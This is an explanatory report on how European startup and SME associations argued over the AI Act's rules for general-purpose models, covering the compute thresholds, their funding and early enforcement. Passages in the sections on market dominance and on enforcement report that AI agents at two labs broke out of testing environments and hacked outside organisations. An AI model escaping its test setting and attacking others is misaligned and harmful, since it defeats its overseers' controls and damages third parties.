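# European startup and SME associations on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

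## The four associations and the rules they argued about

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. A shorter part, which lawmakers added late, deals with general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the language models behind chatbots. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into many products.

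Four associations that speak for smaller technology firms lobbied over the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance and Allied for Startups lobby at EU level, France Digitale represents startups and their investors, and the KI Bundesverband (German AI Association) represents AI companies in Germany. All four wanted help for startups and for SMEs, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. They disagreed over whether the law should regulate models at all and, if so, whose models. A firm's place in the supply chain explains only part of this disagreement.

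### A model, a tool and an employer

Suppose a laboratory trains a large language model. A ten-person firm pays for access to the model through an API, which lets the firm's software send requests to the laboratory's. The firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool to draw up shortlists.

The model is the result of the training and has no particular purpose. The tool is an AI *system*, which is a model plus the software and instructions that give it a particular task. A *provider*, under the Act, is a company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The laboratory is therefore the provider of the model, and the ten-person firm is the provider of the tool. To the laboratory, the small firm and the employer are both *downstream firms*, because the firm builds a product on the laboratory's model and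 the employer uses that product in its business. Recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, so the tool is a *high-risk system*. Its provider has to manage risks, keep technical documentation and check the tool against the Act's requirements before selling it.

Suppose the tool ranks women below equally qified men. The cause may be the text the laboratory used to train its model, which the small firm has never seen, or the way the firm set up the ranking, which the laboratory knows nothing about. If the law puts every duty on the small firm as the tool's provider, its ten people must answer for training data they cannot inspect, and if it puts every duty on the laboratory, the laboratory must guard against uses it did not choose.

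Firms made both complaints in *Towards the finish line* (2023), the KI Bundesverband's paper for the last round of negotiations. super.AI, which extracts information from documents using its own, open-source and bought-in models, said it depended heavily on OpenAI whenever it used GPT-4. It could only hope that OpenAI would comply with the law in time. It asked whether it would have to stop using the model if it suspected otherwise, and who would be liable. Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, argued that a developer cannot reduce risks or assess bias in its data without knowing what customers intend to do with the model.

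### How models got into the law

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 classified AI by use. It banned a few practices, set requirements for high-risk systems, and contained no articles on general-purpose models. A recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, but the model itself would not.

The European Parliament and the Council both wanted to change this. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022. It wanted general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes to meet the high-risk requirements, with the Commission setting the details in a later act. The KI Bundesverband read this as classing all general-purpose AI as high-risk. That somewhat overstates the Council's position, which exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions.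 But a laboratory that wanted customers in recruitment, a high-risk use, could not have used the exemption.

The European Parliament voted on its own version on 14 June 2023. Its Article 28b covered *foundation models*, then the term for roughly what the final Act calls GPAI models. Parliament gave their developers a separate list of duties on data governance, performance, energy use, technical documentation and transparency, rather than classing the models as high-risk. These duties applied however customers used the models.

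Parliament, Council and Commission then met in trilogues, the closed negotiations that settle an EU law. By November 2023, disagreement over foundation models was holding up a deal. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing any rules for them in the Act. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the three governments held that the risk lies in applications of AI and not in the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, with the results of bias studies and the intended uses, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Companies would have to follow the code, but could be sanctioned only after repeated breaches.

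Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) steering the law, had said three days earlier that he did not want to leave the matter to later acts. Agence Europe judged that a graded compromise, with duties rising with a system's potential impact, seemed to be becoming less likely, but the negotiators agreed on one about three weeks later.

### The two tiers

Article 53 of the final Act requires every provider of a GPAI model to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. This last duty matters most to a ten-person firm building on a model. It gives the firm a legal claim to a description of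 the model, though not access to the training data.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, does not have to produce the technical documentation or the information for downstream firms. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. This exception does not apply to models in the upper tier.

That tier, under Article 55, covers *GPAI models with systemic risk*. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) is one. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The laboratory in the example must meet the Article 53 duties whatever its size, but the Article 55 duties apply only if its model is among the largest or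 the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk.

The political deal dates from December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for GPAI providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The 2024 text gave providers of models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed other parts of the Act.

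Both camps could see part of their position in the law. It regulates models, as Parliament wanted, but places most of the burden on a few of them.

### Members and money

Of the four associations, the KI Bundesverband has the most known model developers among its members and the best-documented finances. It claimed over 400 members in July 2023 and over 590 in November 2025 (KI Bundesverband, 2025). Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 635 members on 31 May 2026, of whom 66 are individuals. The only main source of income listed is membership fees, which came to between €180,001 and €190,000 in 2025, or roughly €300 a member. The association declared no donations and no public grants above €10,000. It reported spending €70,001 to €80,000 on lobbying, with one full-time post for the work. These figures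 may be incomplete because a wholly owned subsidiary, the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz, also lobbies for the association and has its own register entry.

Aleph Alpha's place in the 2023 paper reflects the KI Bundesverband's ties to model developers. Since November 2025 the association's five-person board has included Andreas Blattmann, a co-founder of the model developer Black Forest Labs, whom the association introduced as a strong voice for European foundation models. Robert Kilian, the board member for regulation, is chief legal officer of another AI company, Noxtua. Downstream firms such as super.AI are also members, so the association has to represent companies with opposing interests in Article 53, those that want information about models and those that have to produce it.

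After changing its statutes, the association admitted its first large corporate members in June 2026, including the engine maker Deutz, the coffee retailer Tchibo and the IT company Cancom, according to KI Bundesverband's *Nach Satzungsreform* (2026). Corporate members must have an AI department with at least ten full-time staff. None of these three is a big model developer, and the new members probably strengthen the side of the membership that buys or adapts models. The fee income for 2025 does not include their fees.

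France Digitale has both kinds of member too. Its director general, Maya Noël, told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath on 16 April 2026 that its members included more than 2,000 companies, alongside venture capital funds (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 29*, 2026). Noël divided the companies into producers of technology, such as the cloud company OVH, and consumers of it, such as the medical booking service Doctolib. In the association's annual survey, more than 70% of members described themselves as dependent on American technology. Noël also defended the French model developer Mistral AI, though without calling it a member, and asked what the point was of putting public money into such a company and then not letting it grow in France.

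Investors have unusual influence at France Digitale. According to its *Who are we?*, members elect a board of six entrepreneurs and six investors. A venture fund can hold shares in both a model developer and the developer's customers, so its interests may differ from those of a ten-person company.

The inquiry examined the members' money far more than the association's own. Its chairman, Philippe Latombe, pressed Noël on cloud credits, the free computing that American suppliers give to young companies. Latombe said that some medical startups had praised Amazon's cloud in a legislative debate while relying on Amazon's credits. Noël called the credits anti-competitive but conceded that open confrontation is hard for anyone who is dependent, and denied that France Digitale had lobbied the finance ministry to soften a planned limit on them. The exchange, recorded in the Assemblée nationale transcript,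 is relevant to all four associations because a large supplier can have influence in an association without sponsoring it, if enough of the members depend too heavily on that supplier to risk a dispute.

DIGITAL SME's members are mostly downstream. In its 2022 statement, *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, the association claimed a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized IT firms. It said such firms lack the money and technical resources to train the models behind cutting-edge AI, so they use other companies' models through APIs. It described the developers of those models as a handful of companies based outside Europe. If that is accurate, a rule that binds the developers would cost hardly any of DIGITAL SME's members anything.

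In *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, Silva, Vranken and Bank describe DIGITAL SME as a trade association that takes no money from Big Tech. They write for groups that campaign against Big Tech lobbying and quote the association's secretary-general in support of their findings, so their description comes from a sympathetic source and is not an audit. DIGITAL SME's AI services include an EU-funded training project, so if any funder's influence is worth questioning, it may be the EU's.

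### Who speaks for small firms

DIGITAL SME ended the same 2022 statement by accusing Big Tech companies of using "shell organisations" to pass themselves off as representatives of startups and SMEs, and lobbying groups of working to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. It named no organisation, but cited as evidence a letter that three MEPs had sent in July to the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola.

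The three were Paul Tang, Christel Schaldemose and René Repasi, all social democrats. Their letter concerned two earlier laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. According to Techzine's *Big tech 'shadow lobbying' under fire in European Parliament*, they alleged that large technology companies had paid for campaigns without disclosing the money or entering the EU's transparency register, and they called the work of such shell organisations "outrageous". That report names none of the organisations either. DIGITAL SME applied the accusation to the AI Act, so the letter itself is poor evidence about who was lobbying on general-purpose AI and no evidence about Allied for Startups.

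The same three MEPs named their targets in formal complaints to the transparency register, which L'Indipendente's *Google, Meta e Amazon accusate di fare lobby occulta nell'UE* (2022) dates to 13 October 2022. Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying* lists eight: Google, Meta and Amazon; the industry groups CCIA and IAB Europe; and three bodies that speak for small firms, SME Connect, the Connected Commerce Council and Allied for Startups. These complaints were also about the two earlier laws.

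Allied for Startups denied any wrongdoing. Its spokesperson, Inés Moreno-Alonso, said in Lomas's *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints* (2022) that it consisted of over 40 independent non-profit startup associations, which voted on its mandate every year, and that it had been in the transparency register since 2015. Its published rules fit that account. Under Allied for Startups' *Membership*, only non-profit startup organisations vote on the mandate, priorities and board. Affiliates, which can be for-profit companies, may support and take part in its activities but not vote. Allied for Startups therefore represents startups indirectly, through associations, and no individual firm, downstream or otherwise, has a vote. Its *Shaping policy, empowering innovation* reports that the number of member associations has grown from 14 to more than 40.

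The voting rules do not determine who funds Allied for Startups, though. Amazon sponsors it, according to *Feeling pressure, Amazon ramps up its EU lobbying*, by the Dutch research group SOMO. Silva and colleagues, who studied the people registered for EU workshops in March 2024, count Google's parent company, Alphabet, among its members, although under the current rules Alphabet could only be an affiliate without a vote. The German campaign group LobbyControl includes Allied for Startups on a list of "astroturfing" associations, meaning groups that imitate a grassroots movement on behalf of a funder.

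The links to Amazon and Alphabet matter for the AI Act because both companies develop general-purpose models. But the links alone don't justify the term "astroturfing", which implies that the member associations' votes don't really decide the positions. To judge that, one would want to know what share of the budget the big companies supply, or to see a case where the mandate followed a sponsor against the members. Positions that suit a sponsor can also suit startups. In a reply to another campaign group, Allied for Startups (2026) argued that broad limits on lawful targeted advertising would hurt young companies most, since they need cheap ways to find customers. That argument suits Google and Meta, which sell the advertising, but it may still be true. The reply did not address funding.

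In September 2025 Allied for Startups and OpenAI, which the GPAI rules bind directly, held a one-day policy "hackathon" in Brussels. The 63 participants, including staff of the EU's AI Office, had under four hours to draft proposals for spreading the use of AI. *Hacktivate AI*, the report published under both organisers' names, contains twenty proposals, ranging from training vouchers to a regulatory grace period for first-time adopters. It includes a disclaimer that these are not official positions of either organiser. Allied for Startups was openly setting a policy agenda with the largest supplier of many of the startups it represents, and OpenAI stands to gain from faster adoption whichever startups succeed.

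## The argument for putting the duties on the largest model providers

Allied for Startups drew up proposals with OpenAI, while DIGITAL SME wanted the law to give more of the compliance work to OpenAI and the few companies like it. DIGITAL SME based its argument on how much a small firm can know about a model it rents.

### What a small firm cannot check

In its 2022 statement, DIGITAL SME reasoned roughly as follows:

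1. Small firms rent large models through APIs.
2. API access does not show a firm the training data or how the developer built the model. The firm therefore cannot meet legal requirements that depend on either.
3. Hundreds of small firms may build on the same few models. If the developers check their models before selling access, the smaller firms have less to check themselves.
4. The developers should therefore carry "a fair share of the burden" and make their models conform to the Act "as much as possible" before putting them on the market.

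For the second step, DIGITAL SME cited five articles of the draft law, all of which set requirements for high-risk systems. It argued that a small firm would lack the source data covered by Article 10 and could not write the full technical documentation required by Article 11. The firm could not build accuracy and robustness into someone else's model (Article 15). The firm also could not guarantee that the developer had managed risk (Article 9) and quality (Article 17) properly, so it would have to rely on the developer's good faith.

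This argument is stronger for some of the articles than for others. Articles 10 and 11 are obstacles for the ten-person firm with the recruitment tool. But the firm can detect bias without the training data by running a thousand test applications through the tool and counting how often it ranks women below equally qualified men. It does need the data to find the cause. The firm may also know more than the developer about some risks, such as employers rejecting everyone below a certain rank without reading the applications.

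A model developer can document its data and run general tests once for everybody, but it cannot test every product that customers will build. DIGITAL SME's phrase "as much as possible" allows for this. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the duties similarly, according to who controls each part of a system and who can foresee the harm. On that view, developers are responsible for transparency and safety work on the model, and the firms that adapt or use it are responsible for managing the risks of their particular use.

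A bigger problem with limiting the duties to large developers is that the second step supports duties on every model developer that sells to other firms, whatever its size. The recruitment firm knows just as little about the training data if it rents its model from a twenty-person startup. Only the third step, about cost, supports treating large developers differently. A developer with hundreds of customers can spread the cost of an assessment across all of them, while the same assessment might ruin a startup with five.

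### The December 2023 proposal

DIGITAL SME's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, published just before the negotiating round of 6 December 2023, responded to the French, German and Italian paper on self-regulation. DIGITAL SME welcomed deregulation for model developers that were startups or medium-sized firms, but wanted the law to regulate "large, dominant" ones because they would otherwise push responsibility for compliance onto their customers.

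Developers of "very large foundation models" would have to pass a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the model. This was a heavy demand, since the Commission's draft let most providers of high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, do their own check.

DIGITAL SME suggested defining "very large" by three thresholds:

- computing power
- number of end users
- number of business users

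DIGITAL SME based its thresholds on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, which uses numbers of end users and business users, together with turnover or market value, to identify "gatekeepers". DIGITAL SME added computing power. It called the thresholds complementary but gave no figures and did not say whether a model had to pass one of them or all three.

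DIGITAL SME's president, Oliver Grün, said that the law should regulate base models only "if they dominate the market". Dominance is a reasonable guide to some of the problems the association cared about, because a dominant supplier can write contracts that leave its customers with the legal risk, and a flaw in a widely used model turns up in hundreds of products.

Market dominance is not a reliable guide to how dangerous a model is. A new model with no customers can be as capable as the market leader's. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. The number of people using the companies' products had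 no bearing on either case. A dominance test would probably have covered both companies, but only because the firms with the most capable models also have very many customers. It would miss a less popular developer with an equally capable model.

### What DIGITAL SME got

The negotiators chose computing power as the main test and set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The two user counts remain in Annex XIII of the Act, among the criteria the Commission can use to designate a model as having systemic risk. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

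DIGITAL SME's *The EU agrees on rules to support the uptake of trustworthy AI* welcomed the agreement. The association thought the threshold "likely includes only three US-based companies right now", which it did not name, and would give small firms legal certainty when they built on very large models.

The Act has no compulsory third-party conformity assessment for models, so the welcome was too generous. Under Article 55, the providers of the largest models do their own evaluations. These cover systemic risks, which the Act defines as specific to the most advanced models and able to affect the whole EU market. The recruitment firm would learn very little about whether its tool treats women fairly from an evaluation of whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks.

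The firm gets more help from its right to information under Article 53. DIGITAL SME wanted the duties to fall only on large providers, but that article also binds small developers. DIGITAL SME did not mention small developers' duties in its welcoming statement. Yet those duties follow from its own point about what customers cannot see, and most of its members probably benefit from them because they buy models.

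### Three models and two lines

To see which developers fall into which tier, one needs an estimate of training compute. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

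The Act itself sets the upper threshold, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower one. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

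| Model | Training compute | Against 10^23 FLOP | Against 10^25 FLOP | Likely duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | Just below | Far below | None as a GPAI model |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 63 times the line | About two-thirds of the line | Article 53 |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 360 times the line | 3.6 times the line | Articles 53 and 55 |

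The smallest model falls just below the lower threshold, but the Commission's first proposal would have covered it. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, reports that the draft set the lower threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission explained that several of the models used to set the draft figure were research projects by non-commercial groups, which it considered unrepresentative.

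The higher threshold fits awkwardly with the Act's recital 98, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The 7-billion-parameter model is well past that size. The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a one-billion-parameter model, but by the formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach that figure. A larger model trained on less text can therefore fall below the threshold. Under the guidelines, a model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks competently, and a model far above it does not count if it can only transcribe speech.

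Under the Act, a European startup that trained the 70-billion-parameter model and sold access to it would have to meet all of Article 53. DIGITAL SME's proposal would have spared the startup these duties if it had few users and the compute threshold was at least 10^25.

A firm that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the modification must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or further training on about 5 trillion tokens. If the recruitment firm trained the model further on 100 million tokens of job advertisements and applications, it would use about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

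A firm that neither knows the original compute nor can estimate it has to use a fallback threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10^23 FLOP, which the 70-billion-parameter model would reach after about 80 billion tokens. The recruitment firm is still far below that. Few of DIGITAL SME's members are likely to become model providers by accident, and that matters more to them than exactly where the upper threshold is set.

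However, the test measures the compute used to modify a model, and even brief training can remove a model's safeguards. Teichmann still regards the point at which a modifier becomes a provider as a serious grey area, and suggests looking at how far the model's behaviour has changed or whether the firm has put it to a high-risk use. Either would track risk better than compute does, but a small firm would find it harder to know in advance whether it counted as a provider.

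### How the 10^25 line has aged

DIGITAL SME's count of three companies was soon out of date. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. The number must be higher now, since a model that has passed this threshold stays above it.

Some European models have probably crossed the line too. Mistral Large 2, which Mistral AI released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters. By the formula above, it would reach the line with about 13.6 trillion training tokens, fewer than the 15 trillion in the two larger examples. Mistral has not published the number of tokens it used, so this is a guess, but a line meant to exclude SMEs may have covered a European startup's model within a year of the deal.

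In a document of 20 January 2025, the French government urged the Commission to update the threshold and the other criteria for systemic risk before the duties began to apply that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). An update would not necessarily have raised the threshold, but a higher one would have suited startups such as Mistral, which France's economy ministry was promoting. The Commission has the power to change the threshold, but it was still 10^25 when the guidelines came out in July.

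Raising the threshold would fix only one of its faults. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training, so a model below 10^25 FLOP today can outperform one that was above it in 2023. A fixed threshold therefore catches more and more ordinary models and may also miss some dangerous ones. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but keeps the measure because developers can estimate it fairly easily. It has also left open the use of benchmarks in future. This is a fair defence of using compute as a first filter, but a weaker defence of keeping the threshold fixed.

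DIGITAL SME has also taken its complaint about dominance to competition law. It lists among its publications a paper calling for the EU to designate AI gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act and investigate partnerships between AI companies. In its January 2025 document, France also asked for that law to cover the whole AI supply chain. Competition law seems the better place for the argument, because a competition authority can deal with unfair contracts without deciding whether a model is dangerous. DIGITAL SME still describes strict regulation of foundation models as one of its aims, but in October 2025 it published an article arguing for delaying enforcement of the AI Act.

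### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office can now demand information from model providers, evaluate their models and restrict sales. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that the Office now expected providers to have their documentation ready.

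The Commission asked AI developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It did not publish a list of these developers. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv only that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

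DIGITAL SME expected the upper tier to cover three companies. Enforcement of the lower tier has already reached 30, so it extends well beyond the largest providers. The names of those 30 are not public, so nobody outside the Commission can say how many are small European developers.

The largest providers have still received the closest attention. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about the summer's break-outs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In early December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission's legal position is uncertain, Stanciuc notes, because the Act exempts research and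 both incidents happened during tests.

These cases have revived DIGITAL SME's idea of outside checks, though the concern is now safety rather than cost. According to Uuk, three civil society groups pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including how much compute a provider has used. Otherwise, a provider could stay out of the upper tier by understating its compute.

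The system works for the recruitment firm only if the firm receives a usable description of the model it builds on. This is hard to judge from outside, because providers owe the description only to their customers and the authorities. The closest public evidence is the training summary, and Euractiv reported in August that many developers had released only sketchy summaries or none at all. Developers that neglect a public document may not take more care over the description they give customers.

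Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, so a firm that receives poor documentation from a model provider can now complain. The channel reduces the reliance on good faith that DIGITAL SME objected to in 2022. But a firm whose product runs on a single supplier's model takes a commercial risk when it reports that supplier, so the firms that depend most on one developer may be the least willing to use the channel.

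## The argument for regulating uses and not models

Unlike DIGITAL SME, which wanted most of the duties to fall on the developers of general-purpose models, Allied for Startups, France Digitale and the KI Bundesverband wanted most of them to fall on the firms that apply the models. Their argument, which goes back to the Commission's 2021 draft, is that AI is dangerous because of what people do with it, so the law should attach duties to risky uses. A general-purpose model has no set use, they argued, so nobody can say how risky it is until a firm applies it to something. A firm that chooses to apply it to a risky task should answer for that choice.

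Adigital's *European startup and AI associations call for an AI Act* (2023), a joint statement that France Digitale helped to lead, uses an example from the courts to argue for a narrower definition of high-risk systems. A search engine that helps lawyers find past decisions poses much less risk than an assistant that suggests to a judge how long a prison sentence should be. The example also supports regulating uses rather than models. The same language model could run both tools, so even a regulator who knew everything about the model could not tell from that which tool was riskier.

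The argument for regulating uses and not models is strong against duties that depend on the use. Hub France IA, a French AI association, made it against the Council's version of the law in *Position paper sur l'orientation générale de la proposition de règlement* (2023). Several parties often build a pre-trained model together, especially in open source, and they cannot foresee every purpose or every combination with other software. A developer cannot plan human oversight for a recruitment tool without knowing that its model will be used for recruitment. But it does know what data it trained on, how the model scored in tests and who has access to its servers, and it can document all of this without knowing how the model will be used. The argument does not apply to duties to document such facts, and the three associations differed in how far they admitted this.

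### Allied for Startups' three reasons

In *Ensuring a fair and proportionate AI Act for startups* (2023), published two days before Parliament's vote in June, Allied for Startups said that Parliament's text served startups better than the Commission's. At this stage it warned only against "overregulating" foundation models, because many startups rely on them to grow.

By October, Allied for Startups opposed any rules for general-purpose systems or foundation models. Its paper *The AI Act is an opportunity to provide regulatory stability for startups* gave legal ambiguity, barriers to growth, and overlap with existing law as the reasons.

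It argued that putting rules for models into a law organised by purpose would create ambiguity, because startups could no longer tell from a system's purpose whether it counted as risky. That was a fair complaint about the Council's text, which based a general-purpose system's duties on how someone might use it. It is less convincing against Parliament's text, which listed the duties separately, so a developer could follow them without first working out whether its model was high-risk.

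Allied for Startups argued that burdensome duties would keep startups out of the market for models and leave other startups with fewer models to build on. As evidence, it cited a survey in which 45% of startups considered their AI system to be general-purpose.

Allied for Startups gave copyright as an example of overlap with existing law. Parliament wanted developers to publish a detailed summary of their training data, which the association called unworkable and already covered by the Copyright Directive. The summary may burden small developers, but it does not duplicate the directive, which lets rights holders opt out of commercial data mining without requiring developers to disclose what they used. A publisher that has opted out therefore cannot easily check whether a developer complied.

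*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), an interview study, found that companies struggled most with overlapping EU laws, rather than with the AI Act itself. It singles out overlaps with the rules on medical devices, machinery and financial services. These rules cover particular products or sectors rather than models. A law on uses would apply in the same areas, so moving duties from models to uses would probably create more overlap.

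### Where the 45% comes from

The figure comes from the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) by appliedAI, a Munich-based initiative that promotes the use of AI. The initiative ran the survey with national AI associations, including the KI Bundesverband and Hub France IA. Between mid-October and mid-November 2022, 113 companies from Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden took part, and 112 answered the question about general-purpose AI. The 45% is therefore about 50 companies.

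That sample is small and not random. The survey cites an estimate that Europe, including Britain, had 1,600 AI startups in 2019. Organisations with a stake in the law helped recruit respondents, and worried companies may have been more likely to reply. According to the survey, it is also unclear how well respondents knew the Act.

The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. The questionnaire asked companies whether their AI *system* was general-purpose, meaning that it could perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions, and that others might use it in different contexts or build it into other systems. A company selling speech recognition to both hospitals and call centres could reasonably have said yes, and so could one whose chatbot ran entirely on someone else's model. The questionnaire did not ask whether the company had trained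 a model, so the 45% figure does not distinguish firms that make models from firms that only use them.

Allied for Startups nevertheless wrote that the 45% would be subject to the proposed obligations. Parliament's text, by then four months old, placed the duties on developers of models "trained on broad data at scale". The number would probably be even smaller under the law in force, since the Commission's guidelines exclude models that can only transcribe speech. The survey shows how broadly the term "general-purpose" could be interpreted in 2022, which supports the complaint about ambiguity better than the one about barriers.

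Allied for Startups' *Exploring the impact of the AI Act on Startups in Europe survey* reports that 16% of founders would consider giving up AI development or leaving the EU. The survey's summary also says 16%, but its main text says around 12%. Companies could tick several answers, so the two figures may just use different denominators. Eighteen companies are 16% of the 113 respondents and 13% of the 142 answers. Allied for Startups left out the main text's finding that about 16% expected the Act to help their business.

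Till Klein, who co-wrote the survey, was also less hostile to rules for models than the associations that quoted the figure. Klein called regulating general-purpose AI "a reasonable idea" because most large models come from outside the EU, but worried that nobody had assessed the consequences.

### France Digitale and "regulating mathematics"

The joint statement of March 2023, whose two contacts both worked for France Digitale, asked lawmakers not to write new provisions for every application that caught the public's attention. Its example was ChatGPT, which had been released less than four months earlier. It said the Commission's draft already contained duties for generative AI and that lawmakers should build on those.

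The draft's duties were limited, requiring companies to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and to label deepfakes. An applicant chatting with a recruitment bot would have learned that it was a bot, but the ten-person firm behind it would have received no information about the underlying model. The statement also called for rules general enough to last until the Act's first revision, and a rule for all general-purpose models arguably meets that requirement better than one written for chatbots.

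France Digitale's best-known line came after the December deal, when it said that it had asked Europe to regulate the uses of the technology and not the technology as such, and that the result "amounts to regulating mathematics". *Europe's AI Act Stirs Mixed Reaction from Tech Companies*, published by the cryptocurrency news site CryptoPolitan, includes the quotation, but Reuters' round-up, *EU clinches deal on landmark AI Act* (2023), does not. The quotation's exact wording is therefore less certain than that of the associations' own papers.

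This argument would also count against EU chemicals law. The AI Act puts duties on a company that places a model on the market, but it does not stop anyone from calculating the numbers that make up the model. Chemicals law similarly puts duties on companies that sell substances with many possible uses, without regulating chemistry itself. Manufacturers have to pass safety information to the firms that buy from them, and those firms are responsible for what they make.

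In the same article, France Digitale also complained that high-risk systems would need a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, and that getting one is slow and expensive. But this requirement comes from the Act's rules on uses, so a law without rules on models would still have included it.

Since then France Digitale has published little about the duties on models. Its position of 26 March 2026 on the AI Omnibus covers sandboxes, the use of personal data to detect bias, and start dates for the high-risk rules, but not GPAI providers' duties. The bill was mainly about other parts of the Act, so the omission does not show that France Digitale changed its mind. But saying little about these duties is convenient for an association whose members include model developers, their customers and their investors.

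### Who else wanted it, and who gains

Allied for Startups responded to the deal on 10 December in *Startups concerned about last-minute requirements on GPAI models agreed in AI trilogues* (2023). The group's EU director, Inés Moreno-Alonso, said the new obligations would affect startups' ability to "create and employ" GPAI models. The release describes the drawbacks for startups that create models but does not mention that startups using someone else's models would gain a right to information.

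Larger companies' lobby groups made the same argument. DIGITALEUROPE's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023) backed rules for "the uses of AI, not the technology itself" and said that the late attempt to regulate foundation models had reversed this approach. *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (Meyer, 2023) reported that the industry group CCIA, whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, predicted that AI companies and talent would leave Europe. But Jeannette Gorzala, vice president of the European AI Forum, which speaks for entrepreneurs, said the provisions for smaller players would strengthen Europe's AI startups.

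KI Bundesverband president Jörg Bienert wrote in the association's July 2023 paper that big American and Chinese companies would cope with any regulation and even ask for more, because it gives them a "defensible moat" against newcomers. CCIA's complaint that December fits poorly with his claim, because CCIA lobbies for several of those companies and was asking for less regulation.

The claim that large AI companies favour regulation because it keeps out competitors still has support. In June 2026 Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, accused American competitors of "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing). According to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), Mensch believes that OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation simply to stop competitors from catching up. Mensch runs one of those competitors, so he is not a neutral source. Even if he is right about their motives, the argument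 only applies to rules that burden small developers. Duties that start with the very largest models cannot keep a newcomer out, although they may slow one that is catching up, as Mistral is trying to do.

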